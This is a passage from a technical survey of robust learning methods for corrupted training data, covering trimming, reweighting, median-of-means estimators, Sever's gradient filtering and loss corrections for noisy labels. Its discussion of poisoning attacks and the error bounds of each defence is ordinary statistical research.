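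The method also worked without labels. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% digits and 30% pictures of clothing, and after five rounds 97% of the selected images were digits. With 40% clothing, the method failed, and the generator still produced pictures of clothing after five rounds.

These results date from 2018, and recent ones are more mixed. Trimming still works well when the errors stand out. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) reports a test on 2,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 in which an adversary flipped 1% of the labels. This reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression from 99.1% to 89.3%. Trimming 5% of the data raised it to 98.4% and gave every flipped example zero weight.

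*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) considers errors that affect predictions used to make a decision, such as which route to take. Iteratively trimmed least squares beat every other method when the corruption was random Gaussian noise. It did less well relative to the others when the errors were small shifts aimed at changing the decision, because their residuals did not stand out.

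*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tests a related rule on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled by which is better and is used to train language models. The rule discards the pairs with the largest impact on training rather than those with the highest loss. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, only about 30% of the discarded pairs were mislabeled, which is no better than discarding pairs at random.

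Other recent work selects examples at every training step instead of retraining in rounds. In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) draw k examples at random, keep the share q with the lowest losses, and update the model on one of these, chosen at random. An earlier method always used the example with the lowest loss. That method avoids most outliers but often stalls, because it keeps choosing examples that the model already fits and that barely change it. Intermediate values of q, often near the clean share, did better in experiments on regression and classification.

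Haddock and colleagues guarantee steady convergence only when more than s examples fall on each side of the cut, where s is the number of corrupted examples in the whole dataset. With 50 corrupted examples and q = 0.9, each step must compute more than 500 losses. For smaller samples, they give a weaker bound that depends on the chance of picking an outlier.

### A condition under which low loss is a reliable guide

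Maurer and colleagues worked out when minimizing the trimmed loss leads to a good model. They allow any objective of the form

(1/n)[W(1/n)ℓ₍₁₎ + W(2/n)ℓ₍₂₎ + … + W(1)ℓ₍ₙ₎],

where the weight W never increases with rank and is zero beyond some cut-off. Statisticians call such a weighted average of ordered values an L-statistic. Trimmed loss is the case where W is constant up to the cut-off, and a W that slopes down gradually softens the cut.

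The theorem covers mixture contamination in unsupervised tasks, such as clustering. Let F_θ(r) be the share of the observed data on which model θ has a loss of at most r, and let G_θ(r) be the same share for clean data. Choose a good reference model θ₀. The theorem assumes that every model θ whose risk exceeds that of θ₀ by more than some δ satisfies

F_θ(r) < βG_θ₀(r) for every r up to some r*,

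where β is less than 1 − ε. Since a share 1 − ε of the data is clean, F_θ₀(r) is at least (1 − ε)G_θ₀(r). Combining the two inequalities gives

F_θ(r) < [β/(1 − ε)]F_θ₀(r) < F_θ₀(r).

For every small r, a bad model therefore has a loss of at most r on fewer of the observed examples than θ₀ does. If W cuts off at the share F_θ₀(r*), the bad model must have a higher weighted average than θ₀. So the model with the lowest weighted average has a risk within δ of the reference model's.

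The condition means that the corrupted data must not cluster around a wrong model. The previous section's example, with four false readings of 6 added to the clean readings 1 to 6, breaks it because an estimate of 6 fits half the data perfectly. Like Blanchard and colleagues' conditions for label noise, this condition can't be checked from the data alone.

With a sample of n examples, the gap between the observed and expected L-statistic shrinks at least about as fast as ln n/√n. For the hard cut, the bound on this gap is inversely proportional to the share kept, so discarding more data weakens the guarantee. The theorem also concerns the best solution, which is NP-hard to find. The practical algorithm is guaranteed only never to increase the objective, but it still did well in tests. Maurer and colleagues mixed 2,000 pictures of trainers and trousers with 2,000 pictures of other clothing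 and looked for two cluster centres. Their method found recognizable trainers and trousers, while standard clustering produced blurred mixtures that included other garments.

### Setting a loss gap instead of a share

Rockafellian relaxation, which the previous section introduced as a training method for neural networks, replaces the cap with a charge for moving weight. Chen and colleagues minimize

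Σ πᵢℓᵢ + (γ/2) Σ |πᵢ − 1/n|

over the model and the weights. Moving one unit of weight from example i to the example with the lowest loss saves ℓᵢ − ℓ₍₁₎ and costs γ. The move pays only if ℓᵢ exceeds the lowest loss by more than γ, so the method gives zero weight to exactly those examples and moves their weight to the best-fitting one.

For the five losses and γ = 1, the example with loss 10 drops out and the weights become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. With γ = 0.15, the examples with losses 0.3 and 0.4 drop out too, and the easiest example gets a weight of 0.8. Because the user sets a loss gap instead of a share, the number of examples removed depends on the loss function and on how far training has progressed. If the user can estimate the corrupted share, the method of Chen and colleagues can reset γ in each round to remove that share, which brings it close to ordinary trimming.

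*Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* reports a test of its method on 18,623 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, with 65% of the labels wrong. The method reached 72.2% accuracy on clean test images, against 42.1% for ERM stopped at its best validation score. By the end of training, it had removed 10,197 of the 12,104 wrongly labelled images and 1,384 of the 6,519 correctly labelled ones. About 27% of the remaining images had wrong labels.

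Random errors left the correct label the most common, as in Kumar and Amid's test with 80% of labels flipped. The lead here was small, at 35% against about 32.5% for each wrong digit. With 60% wrong labels the lead was larger, and Rockafellian relaxation reached 97.3% accuracy, against 73.8% for ERM. With 10% wrong labels the two methods were nearly equal. On photographs of aeroplanes, birds and cars with 10% wrong labels, Rockafellian relaxation was less accurate than ERM, at 74.7% against 80.5%, and tuning its settings raised its accuracy only to 78.5%.

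Chen and colleagues later tested the method on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it the true corrupted share. With 30% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.5% with the usual cross-entropy loss and from 86.3% to 90.0% with squared error. With absolute error, it fell from 88.3% to 83.0%, though results varied widely between runs. Absolute error already limits the influence of wrong labels, which may leave less for reweighting to correct.

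### Why distributionally robust optimization does the reverse

Distributionally robust optimization uses worst-case weights because it addresses a different problem, in which the training data are correct but the model will be used on a different mix of cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes this as a shift between the training and deployment populations, separate from outliers and label noise. If each weight is capped, the worst case puts all the weight on the examples with the highest losses. A hospital might want this if its model fits patients with a rare condition badly and those patients could become more common.

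This caution is a weakness when the data are corrupted. *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* gives an example in which the cost of a decision x between 0 and 1 is ξx + (1 − x)/2. If ξ is always 0, the best choice is x = 1. If one record in 1,000 wrongly shows ξ = 1,000, the average cost becomes (1 + x)/2 and the best choice is x = 0. Worst-case weights would give the false record even more influence.

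*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) shows the effect in data pruning, which saves computation by training on a subset of the data. EL2N, a common pruning score, favours examples on which the model makes large errors. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the wrong labels were on examples that were hard to classify consistently, 87% of the subset selected using EL2N was corrupted. A model trained on that subset had an accuracy of 6.6%.

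Methods that combine the two approaches, such as the one in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, trim first, which removes the outliers before high losses are emphasized if the trimmed share is large enough. Otherwise, a remaining outlier can get more weight than under ERM. Suppose the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 9 and 10, the last two examples are corrupted, and the bound is only 0.2. Trimming removes the last example, and putting all the weight on the worse half of the rest gives the other corrupted example a weight of one half, compared with one fifth under ERM.

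In the Cox model, a standard survival analysis model of the time until an event, one patient's loss depends on which other patients are still under observation. Sorting individual losses then no longer gives the best weights, so the method adjusts the weights by gradient steps.

### Rare but correct examples

The main objection to trimming is that an example can have a high loss because it is hard, not because its label is wrong. Li and Wang tested this in *Beyond Small-Loss* (2026) on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses, the most common of which has 54 times as many images as the rarest. They trained small classifiers on features from large pretrained image models, a common practice in medical imaging. With 20% to 40% of labels wrong, the loss distributions of correctly and incorrectly labeled images overlapped by 53% to 61%.

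They also tested Co-Teaching, a 2018 method that trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. When 40% of labels were switched to similar diagnoses, its overall accuracy was 68%, but it recognized no cases of three rare diagnoses, one of them a skin cancer. Its average accuracy across the eight diagnoses was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for standard training. The rarest diagnosis makes up less than 1% of the images, so a rule that discards a large part of the data can discard every image of it.

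To prevent the collapse, Li and Wang keep the images whose labels match the predictions of a simple classifier trained on all the data. This rule requires no estimate of the corrupted share. Training on the selected images raised average accuracy to 56.7%, and the model recognized more than half of the cases of each of the three diagnoses. But the rule was no better than selection by loss at finding wrong labels. When both rules selected the same number of images, 82.2% of those chosen by loss had correct labels, compared with 79.2% of those chosen by agreement with the classifier. Overlapping losses therefore can't fully explain the collapse.

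The collapse seems to require both rare classes and systematic errors. It did not occur on a more balanced set of blood cell images. On the skin images with 40% random errors, Co-Teaching beat standard training by 50.5% to 45.4%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' report that class imbalance did not harm Rockafellian relaxation on toxic comments.

Another reply is that no example has to be discarded permanently. Iterative trimming reconsiders every example in each round, and the method of Haddock and colleagues does so at every step. This helps with clean examples that are hard only at first, but does little for those that even the best model fits badly. The theory of Haddock and colleagues excludes such examples by assuming that the correct model has zero loss on every clean example. Where they do occur, the loss alone is not enough to distinguish a rare but correct example from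 a corrupted one, and someone has to check the discarded examples by hand.

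## Estimating the risk or its gradient robustly

Trimming and reweighting protect the average training loss by reducing the influence of examples with high loss. We can instead replace the average with an estimate that a minority of bad values cannot shift far. We can estimate either the risk or its gradient this way, where the gradient is the vector that shows how the risk changes as each parameter changes. The guarantees bound the risk of the chosen model and cover wrong features as well as wrong labels. But besides the bound on the corrupted share, they require an assumption about the clean data, usually that its variance is limited.

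### What a bound on the share leaves open

Suppose a model has zero loss on 98% of clean cases and a loss of L on the other 2%, so its risk is 0.02L. If ε is 2%, a replacement adversary can overwrite the cases with loss L with copies of zero-loss cases. The training data then look the same as they would if the model had zero loss on every clean case, and a method that estimates the risk as zero is wrong by 0.02L. Since L can be arbitrarily large, knowing that ε is 2% does not bound the error.

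Bounding the variance of the clean losses limits how much risk an adversary can hide. In this example, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × L², so if it is at most σ², then L is at most 7.1σ and the hidden risk is at most 0.14σ. For a general share ε, the most an adversary can hide this way is σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is close to σ√ε when ε is small. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this limit. Assuming that every loss lies between 0 and 1 is stronger and gives a smaller error, because overwriting a share ε of the examples then changes the average by at most ε.

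### The median of block averages

Two groups independently introduced the median-of-means estimator in the 1980s. It splits the examples at random into K blocks of equal size, averages the losses within each block, and takes the median of the K averages. It is the mean when there is one block and the median when each block holds one example.

With 1,000 examples and ε̃ = 2%, up to 20 examples may be bad. At worst, each falls in a different block and ruins that block's average. With 40 blocks, half the averages may be ruined, and the median can be very wrong. With 41 blocks, at least 21 are clean, so the median must lie within the range of the clean averages. In general, there must be more than twice as many blocks as bad examples.

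Using more blocks than this minimum usually gives a better estimate. If 20 of 41 averages are ruined and all of those are too high, the median is the highest of the 21 clean ones. A larger clean majority keeps the median closer to the middle of the clean averages. But more blocks also means smaller blocks, whose averages can be skewed. The median is close to the mean only if the averages are spread symmetrically around the mean. The central limit theorem makes this roughly true for large blocks, but not for small ones.

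The table shows both effects for 1,000 losses with a standard deviation of 1. In the third column, the losses are normally distributed and 20 bad examples each ruin a different block, all in the same direction. In the last column, there are no bad examples and the losses follow an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed.

| Blocks | Examples per block | Typical error from 20 bad examples | Error from skew alone |
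|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 24 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, worked out how the error depends on ε and on the number of blocks, K. The average loss on a clean block of n/K examples differs from the risk by about σ√(K/n). Since K must exceed 2εn, the error is of order σ√ε, the same order as the shift an adversary can hide. If the bad examples are a fixed share of the data, the blocks can't grow with the sample and the error stops falling, but if the number of bad examples grows only as √n, the blocks can grow and the error shrinks as n^(−1/4).

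The guarantee of Laforgue and colleagues covers any ε below one half, but the error bound contains a factor that can grow like 1/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2). That expression is 1.4 when ε is 10% and 11 when it is 40%. A user who doesn't know ε can use an overestimate instead, but this makes the error bound larger.

### Choosing a model by its estimated risk

The obvious way to train with such an estimate is to compute it for every candidate model and choose the lowest. This often gives a needlessly large error, because medians don't subtract as averages do. The difference between two models' average losses equals the average of the differences, but the same is not true of medians of block averages. It works better to compare models in pairs:

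minimize over θ the maximum over θ′ of MOM[ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′)],

where MOM is the median of means of the differences in loss. For each model θ, the method finds the rival θ′ that beats it by the largest estimated margin, and it chooses the model for which that margin is smallest.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) developed a median-of-means method for squared error and proved optimal risk bounds when outliers may affect the features, the responses or both. *Robust Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* (Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle, 2018) extended the pairwise method to convex losses, such as the logistic loss, that rise at most in proportion to the change in the prediction. Its theorem requires at least 7/3 times as many blocks as bad examples, so 20 bad examples require at least 47 blocks.

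The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the chosen model's risk minus that of the best candidate. For a linear model with d features, the bound is of order d/n or K/n, whichever is larger. The first term is the usual order of the excess risk when learning d parameters from clean data. The second is of order ε when K is proportional to the number of bad examples. So the bad examples don't change the order of the bound until there are about as many of them as features.

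An excess risk of order ε, which is much better than √ε, also requires that the excess risk grow at least as fast as the squared distance from the best model. Two good models then have similar losses on most examples, and the differences between their losses have a small variance. Without this condition, the bound is generally of order √(K/n).

The theorem's constants are too large for its guarantee to be useful on a small dataset. With K blocks, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−K/2016), which is 2.3% for 47 blocks and reaches 95% only with more than 6,000. The method did far better than the guarantee implies in a simulation with 1,000 examples and 50 features. One corrupted example badly damaged ordinary logistic regression, while the pairwise method stayed accurate with 5% of the data corrupted. However, the algorithm in the simulation only approximates the estimator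 in the theorem, and Chinot and colleagues knew of no proof of how fast it converges.

Catoni's estimator, published in 2012, limits the influence of any one loss without dividing the data into blocks. A simple version finds the number m at which the differences ℓᵢ − m sum to zero after we clip each one to between −c and c. For losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and c = 3, the estimate is 3.25, since the clipped differences are −2.25, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 3. The plain mean is 6, and the mean of the first four losses is 2.5. If the last loss rises to 1,000, the estimate stays at 3.25.

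This version shows why the method requires some knowledge of both ε and σ. Lowering the cut-off c reduces the error from bad examples, which can shift the estimate by roughly εc, but increases the error from cutting off genuine high losses, which is up to about σ²/(4c). The sum of the two is smallest at c = σ/(2√ε), where it equals σ√ε, so someone who knows ε but not σ can't set the cut-off. When ε is 2%, the best cut-off is 3.5σ and the error is about 0.14σ.

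Mathieu and Minsker (2021), in *Excess risk bounds in robust empirical risk minimization*, combined the two ideas by averaging within blocks and then limiting each block's influence. They assume the user knows the ratio of bad to clean examples, or an upper bound on it, and that the adversary adds examples after inspecting the clean ones but removes none. For linear and logistic regression with features in a bounded range, the corruption adds a term of order (O/N)^(3/4) to the excess risk, where O is the number of bad examples and N the number of clean ones. A second step, which searches only near the first solution, reduces this to order O/N. When the ratio is 2%, the term falls from 0.053 to 0.02, ignoring constants.

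This kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy when the data are clean. In *Asymptotic Normality of Robust Risk Minimizers*, Minsker proved that a smooth version of the pairwise method has the same variance as ERM in large clean samples. The proof doesn't cover the plain median of means, and simulations suggest that estimator's errors don't follow a normal distribution even in large samples. The proof also assumes the cut-off is fixed in advance, but in practice Minsker recommends setting it from the spread of the block averages.

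The larger problem is computation. ERM with a convex loss is a convex problem, so descending along the gradient leads to the best model. Replacing the average with a median or a cut-off usually makes the estimated risk non-convex. Estimating the gradient robustly instead can preserve the original problem, but the gradient has one entry per parameter, and robust estimation is harder for a long vector than for a single number.

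### Bad examples that look ordinary one by one

Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of the risk. That gradient is the mean of the loss gradients on individual clean examples. If we could estimate this mean accurately from corrupted data, we could run gradient descent almost as if the data were clean.

Estimating each entry separately isn't enough. Suppose the clean vectors have 100 independent entries, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their typical length is √100 = 10. Now let 10% of the data be copies of the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Its length is also 10, and 1 is an unremarkable value for any entry, so no test of single vectors or single entries would pick it out. Yet the copies shift the mean by 0.1 in every entry, a shift of length 1 overall. The entry-by-entry median shifts even more, by 0.14 in every entry, or 1.4 overall. With 10,000 entries, the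 same corruption shifts the mean by 10 overall.

The copies do leave a trace, because they all lie in the same direction. Along that direction the clean vectors have mean 0 and variance 1, and the copies all have the value 10. The variance of the mixture is therefore

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9.9,

whereas without the copies it would be 1. In every direction at right angles to this one, the variance is 0.9. An algorithm that finds the direction of greatest variance finds the copies, provided there are enough examples to measure the variances reliably.

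The same reasoning gives a guarantee. Suppose a share ε of the vectors is bad and their mean lies at a distance D from the clean mean. They shift the overall mean by εD, and they contribute at least ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. If the variance in every direction is at most V, then D² is at most V/[ε(1 − ε)], and the shift is at most

√[Vε/(1 − ε)].

With ε at 10% and V = 2, the mean shifts by at most 0.47, whether the vectors have 100 entries or 10,000. Bad examples can therefore move the mean far only by inflating the variance in some direction, where we can detect them. An adversary who also removes clean examples can shift the mean further, but only by an amount of order σ√ε.

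### How Sever works

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, built this test into a wrapper for ordinary training procedures. They had first considered a robust estimate of the gradient at every step of gradient descent, an approach that another group developed independently. Checking the variance costs more than a gradient step, and few of the checks removed any examples, so Sever makes the check only after training has finished:

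1. Fit the model to the current examples with the usual procedure.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores are small enough in total, given σ, return the model. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and go back to step 1.

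Because the threshold is random, the chance of removing an example is proportional to its score. In the example with 100 entries, each copy has a score of (10 − 1)² = 81, and clean vectors score 2 on average. The copies all share the highest score, so the first round removes all of them, along with about 2.5% of the clean vectors. When the scores of the bad examples vary, some of them remain after the first round. But as long as bad examples account for most of the total score, each round removes more bad examples than clean ones on average.

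If the gradients vary too much in some direction after a fit, the filter removes examples and leaves a cleaner dataset. Otherwise, the average training gradient must be close to the gradient of the risk, by the argument above. Because training has finished, the average training gradient is close to zero, so the gradient of the risk must also be small.

The theorem turns this into a precise guarantee. It assumes replacement contamination and a set of good examples, making up at least a share 1 − ε of the data, that meets two conditions at every permitted value of the parameters:

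- in every direction, the variance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ²;
- the average gradient of the good examples is within σ√ε of the gradient of the risk.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a model whose risk no small change can reduce at a rate faster than γ + O(σ√ε), where γ measures how far the usual training procedure stops short of a perfect fit. The number of parameters, d, doesn't appear in this bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that naive outlier removal tolerates only corrupted shares of order 1/√d, or about 1% with 10,000 parameters.

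A non-convex risk can have zero gradient at a poor solution, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low risk. If the risk is convex, the excess risk is at most of order (σ√ε + γ)r, where r is the radius of the permitted region. If the risk also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the bound improves to order (σ²ε + γ²)/ξ, because a gradient of length g then implies an excess risk of at most g²/(2ξ).

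Scaman, Even and colleagues (2024) proved a converse in *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles*. If a method learns about the data only through gradients, its worst-case excess risk is at least the squared error of the best gradient estimate, divided by 2ξ. When no example, clean or corrupted, can have an extreme gradient, the part due to corruption is of order ε². When distant data points can have arbitrarily large gradients, they obtain an upper bound of order ε times the variance of the clean data, for ε up to one quarter. At ε = 2%, ε² is 0.0004 and ε is 0.02, before other factors, so the assumption about the data again matters as much as the corrupted share.

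Although the error bound is dimension-free, the second condition typically requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Linear regression requires far more, because an example's gradient contains products of features and can be very large. The theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, which is ten million for 10 features and ε = 10%, ignoring constants. For logistic regression, about d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound on the excess risk is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 when ε is 1%.

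### Corrupted examples with low loss

The reason to look at gradients instead of losses is that coordinated bad examples can have lower losses than clean ones. In the earlier example, with four clean points on the line y = x and a bad one at x = 100, y = 0, ERM fits an almost flat line, and the bad point has the lowest loss. Trimming the example with the highest loss would delete the clean point at x = 4 and keep the bad one.

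By contrast, the bad point has by far the largest gradient. For a line of slope θ, half the squared error has a gradient of x(θx − y), which at the fitted slope is about −1, −4, −9 and −16 for the clean points and +30 for the bad one. To keep the line flat, the bad point's gradient must balance those of all the clean points. Sever would score it about 900, against about 250 for the highest-scoring clean point, and deleting the bad point restores the correct slope.

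Diakonikolas and colleagues used an attack of this kind on a drug-design dataset with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The planted points pushed ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, towards a model that always predicts zero. With 10% corruption, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on the original data. The other defences removed examples based on their loss, the length of their gradient or the distance of their features from the mean, or refitted the model to random subsets. Most did worse than no defence because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the planted ones more influence.

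The second test was spam filtering on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features. The researchers tried 96 settings of an attack designed to evade outlier detection. With 1% corruption, the baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Sever's worst error was 7.34%, still more than twice the 3% error without corruption.

With 3% corruption, 42 of 48 attacks never pushed Sever's error above 7%, but the other six pushed it much higher, to as much as 13.53%. Some planted emails were on the correct side of the first fitted boundary, so their gradient was zero under the loss used here. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other planted emails and the boundary had moved. A third round of removal brought the error for all six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

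Sever held up well against attacks tuned to defeat it, which are the fairest test. On simulated data with 500 features and up to 3% corruption, the most damaging attacks raised its error from 5.8% to at most 9.05%. Attacks tuned against removal by loss pushed that method's error above 30% with only 1.5% of the data corrupted. However, the researchers used clean data to choose the regularization strength for both ridge regression and the spam filter, and a real user wouldn't have clean data.

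### An assumption that corrupted data cannot confirm

The guarantee depends on σ, which describes the gradients of clean examples and can't be measured on corrupted data. Suppose 5% of the genuine patients in a medical dataset have a rare disease, and their gradients all lie 10 units in the same direction from those of the other patients. If the variance within each group is 1, the clean variance in that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75. If an adversary had instead planted those 5% of records, the data would be identical, but the clean variance would be 1.

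With σ² set to 1, Sever deletes the patients with the rare disease. Raising it to 5.75 keeps them, but also keeps any planted records in the same place and makes the guaranteed error 2.4 times as large. Choosing between these values requires knowledge of the disease that the training set does not provide. Rare but correct examples therefore remain a problem when a method uses gradients instead of losses. Diakonikolas and colleagues themselves note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest, so a single limit on the variance describes them poorly.

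The Sever experiments didn't use σ. They ran a practical version of the algorithm, not covered by the theorem, that removes the share p of examples with the highest scores in each of r rounds. In the drug-design test, p was half the true corrupted share and r was 4, so with 10% corruption it removed almost a fifth of the data. The user supplies something close to ε̃, as in trimming, but must also choose the number of rounds, and the spam test shows that one extra round can change the results a lot.

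Later theory comes closer to a method that needs only a bound on the share. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a 2020 routine for estimating a mean vector that takes the share as an input but not σ. The routine relies on stability, which means that deleting any share ε of the clean examples moves their mean by at most δ and their variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. If the clean data have bounded variance and there are enough examples, almost all of the clean examples form a stable set with δ of order √ε. The error is again of order σ√ε. The user can run the method without guessing σ, but needs σ to bound the error.

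Some such assumption is unavoidable, as the example of the hidden costly cases showed. Bounded variance is fairly mild. It doesn't require normally distributed data, or the intact features that Shen and Sanghavi's theorem on iterative trimming requires. Stronger assumptions could reduce the error from order √ε towards order ε, but at the time of the Sever paper, every known method that did better than √ε either made strong assumptions about the distribution, such as normality, or needed a great deal of computation.

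### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent results address goals other than the average loss. Li and colleagues seek a model that withstands both corrupted training data and a later change in the kind of cases it is applied to. Distributionally robust optimization is designed for such a change, but versions that give more weight to high losses can magnify the effect of outliers, as the previous section showed. Li and colleagues instead guard against the worst change that moves the data points by no more than a limited average distance. For the convex losses they study, this amounts to minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so no step favours high losses. They then replace the averages of features in the training updates with robust estimates.

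Their method estimates the worst-case loss to within an error of order √ε under replacement contamination, and needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The problem reduces to ordinary robust learning when the kind of cases does not change, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimization when there are no outliers. The researchers say that many earlier combinations of the two lack at least one of these properties.

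*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) applies the median of block estimates to the average loss over the worst-fitting share α of cases, a common measure of risk in finance. The estimate divides losses above a threshold by α. If the losses have a finite average square, dividing by α can multiply the average square of the quantity being estimated by a factor of order 1/α². For the worst 5% of cases, 1/α² is 400, so the error due to corruption can be about 20 times as large as for the ordinary average.

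Other work extends robust gradient descent to risks that are not convex, where even robust gradients can lead to the wrong minimum if the starting point is poor. One example is phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from the squares of linear measurements, as in some kinds of imaging where detectors record only brightness. Near the true signal the risk has a single minimum, but elsewhere it may have others. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes a method that first finds a starting point from a robust estimate of a covariance matrix, then runs robust gradient descent. An earlier version of the first stage took time exponential in the size of the problem. The 2026 paper gives a tractable algorithm that needs a number of measurements almost proportional to the length of the signal.

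*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) extends this approach to models whose prediction is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the features. It uses phase retrieval to find the starting point, then runs robust gradient descent under replacement contamination.

The unit of corruption can also be larger than one example. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), several related tasks share information, and some may be contaminated. The method treats each task's gradient as one data point and estimates the mean of these points robustly. The bound then has to apply to the share of tasks that are corrupted. If each hospital is a task and 2 of 20 hospitals send unreliable data, the corrupted share is 10%, however many patients each hospital has.

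Time series are harder because neighbouring observations depend on one another. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous state plus noise. One corrupted state affects two steps, the one into it and the one out of it, so 20 corrupted states out of 1,000 can affect 40 of the 999 steps. The paper's methods relax least trimmed squares or estimate the corruption at each step along with the system, and assume the user knows the number of corrupted states.

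For one of these methods, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi prove an error bound whose corruption term is of order √(mε), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of state variables. The proof assumes a stable system and an adversary who picks the times to corrupt without seeing the data. Unlike the error bound in Sever's theorem, this bound grows with dimension, partly because it adds up the errors in all the coefficients. The researchers think the bound is close to the best possible for estimating both the system and the corruption, but probably not for estimating the system alone.

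## Modelling label noise, and what changes when features are corrupted too

The methods so far don't model how the data were corrupted. They can handle almost any kind of corruption, but their estimates usually keep some error that more data can't remove, and they tend to discard correct examples that look unusual. When labels are wrong, we often know more than an upper bound on how many. For example, a laboratory can measure the fraction of sick patients that a diagnostic test misses and the fraction of healthy patients that it wrongly identifies as sick. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives the example of deep mutational scanning, which tests many mutations of a protein at once, with error rates known from earlier experiments.

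Someone who knows these rates can correct for them on average without identifying the wrong labels or discarding any records. The strongest argument for modelling the noise is that the remaining error then shrinks towards zero as the data grow, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Let the labels be +1 and −1, and assume that the chance of a flip can depend on the true label but not on the features. The flip rate ρ₊ is the chance that a true +1 appears in the data as −1, and ρ₋ is the chance that a true −1 appears as +1. If the two rates are equal, both equal the corrupted share ε.

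Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), replaced the loss ℓ with a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. For any fixed prediction, this gives two equations, one for each true label:

(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃(+1) + ρ₊ℓ̃(−1) = ℓ(+1),

ρ₋ℓ̃(+1) + (1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃(−1) = ℓ(−1).

Solving them gives

ℓ̃(+1) = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(+1) − ρ₊ℓ(−1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

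and the formula for ℓ̃(−1) is the same with the signs swapped. The two rates must sum to less than one, as in the work of Blanchard and colleagues.

Suppose both flip rates are 0.2, and a model's prediction has a loss of 0.1 on the true label and 2.0 on the other one. If the recorded label is correct, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 2.0)/0.6 = −0.533. If it is wrong, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.6 = 2.633. The average is 0.8 × (−0.533) + 0.2 × 2.633 = 0.1, which is the loss on the true label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.48.

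The correction makes the loss more variable, widening the gap between its two possible values from 1.9 to 3.17. In the theorem of Natarajan and colleagues, the main term of the excess risk is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), and for linear models it shrinks as 1/√n. Keeping that term the same size as with clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many examples when both rates are 0.2, and 25 times as many when both are 0.4. The theorem makes no assumption about the clean distribution. On simulated data with 40% of the labels flipped, the paper's methods reached more than 88% accuracy.

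With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yt)) for a prediction t and label y, the correction has a simple form. The losses on the two labels differ by exactly yt, so for equal flip rates

ℓ̃(y) = ln(1 + e^(−yt)) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]yt.

The new term is linear in t, so the training problem stays convex. The squared and Huber losses also stay convex, but the hinge loss used in support vector machines does not. As yt grows, the corrected loss falls without limit, so a neural network large enough to fit every observed label can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing the wrong ones.

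Natarajan and colleagues also gave a simpler method, which changes only how much each class counts. If η is the true probability of +1 at some input, the observed probability is

ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η.

The best prediction is +1 when η exceeds one half, which happens when the probability of an observed positive label exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. If a test misses 40% of sick patients and never gives a false positive, the right threshold is 0.3. A patient with a 60% chance of being ill has a 36% chance of a positive label, so a classifier using the usual threshold of 0.5 would call that patient healthy. Giving observed positives a weight of 0.7 and observed negatives a weight of 0.3 during training has the same effect as moving the threshold. The threshold is the only number the user needs, and Natarajan and colleagues chose it by cross-validation in their experiments.

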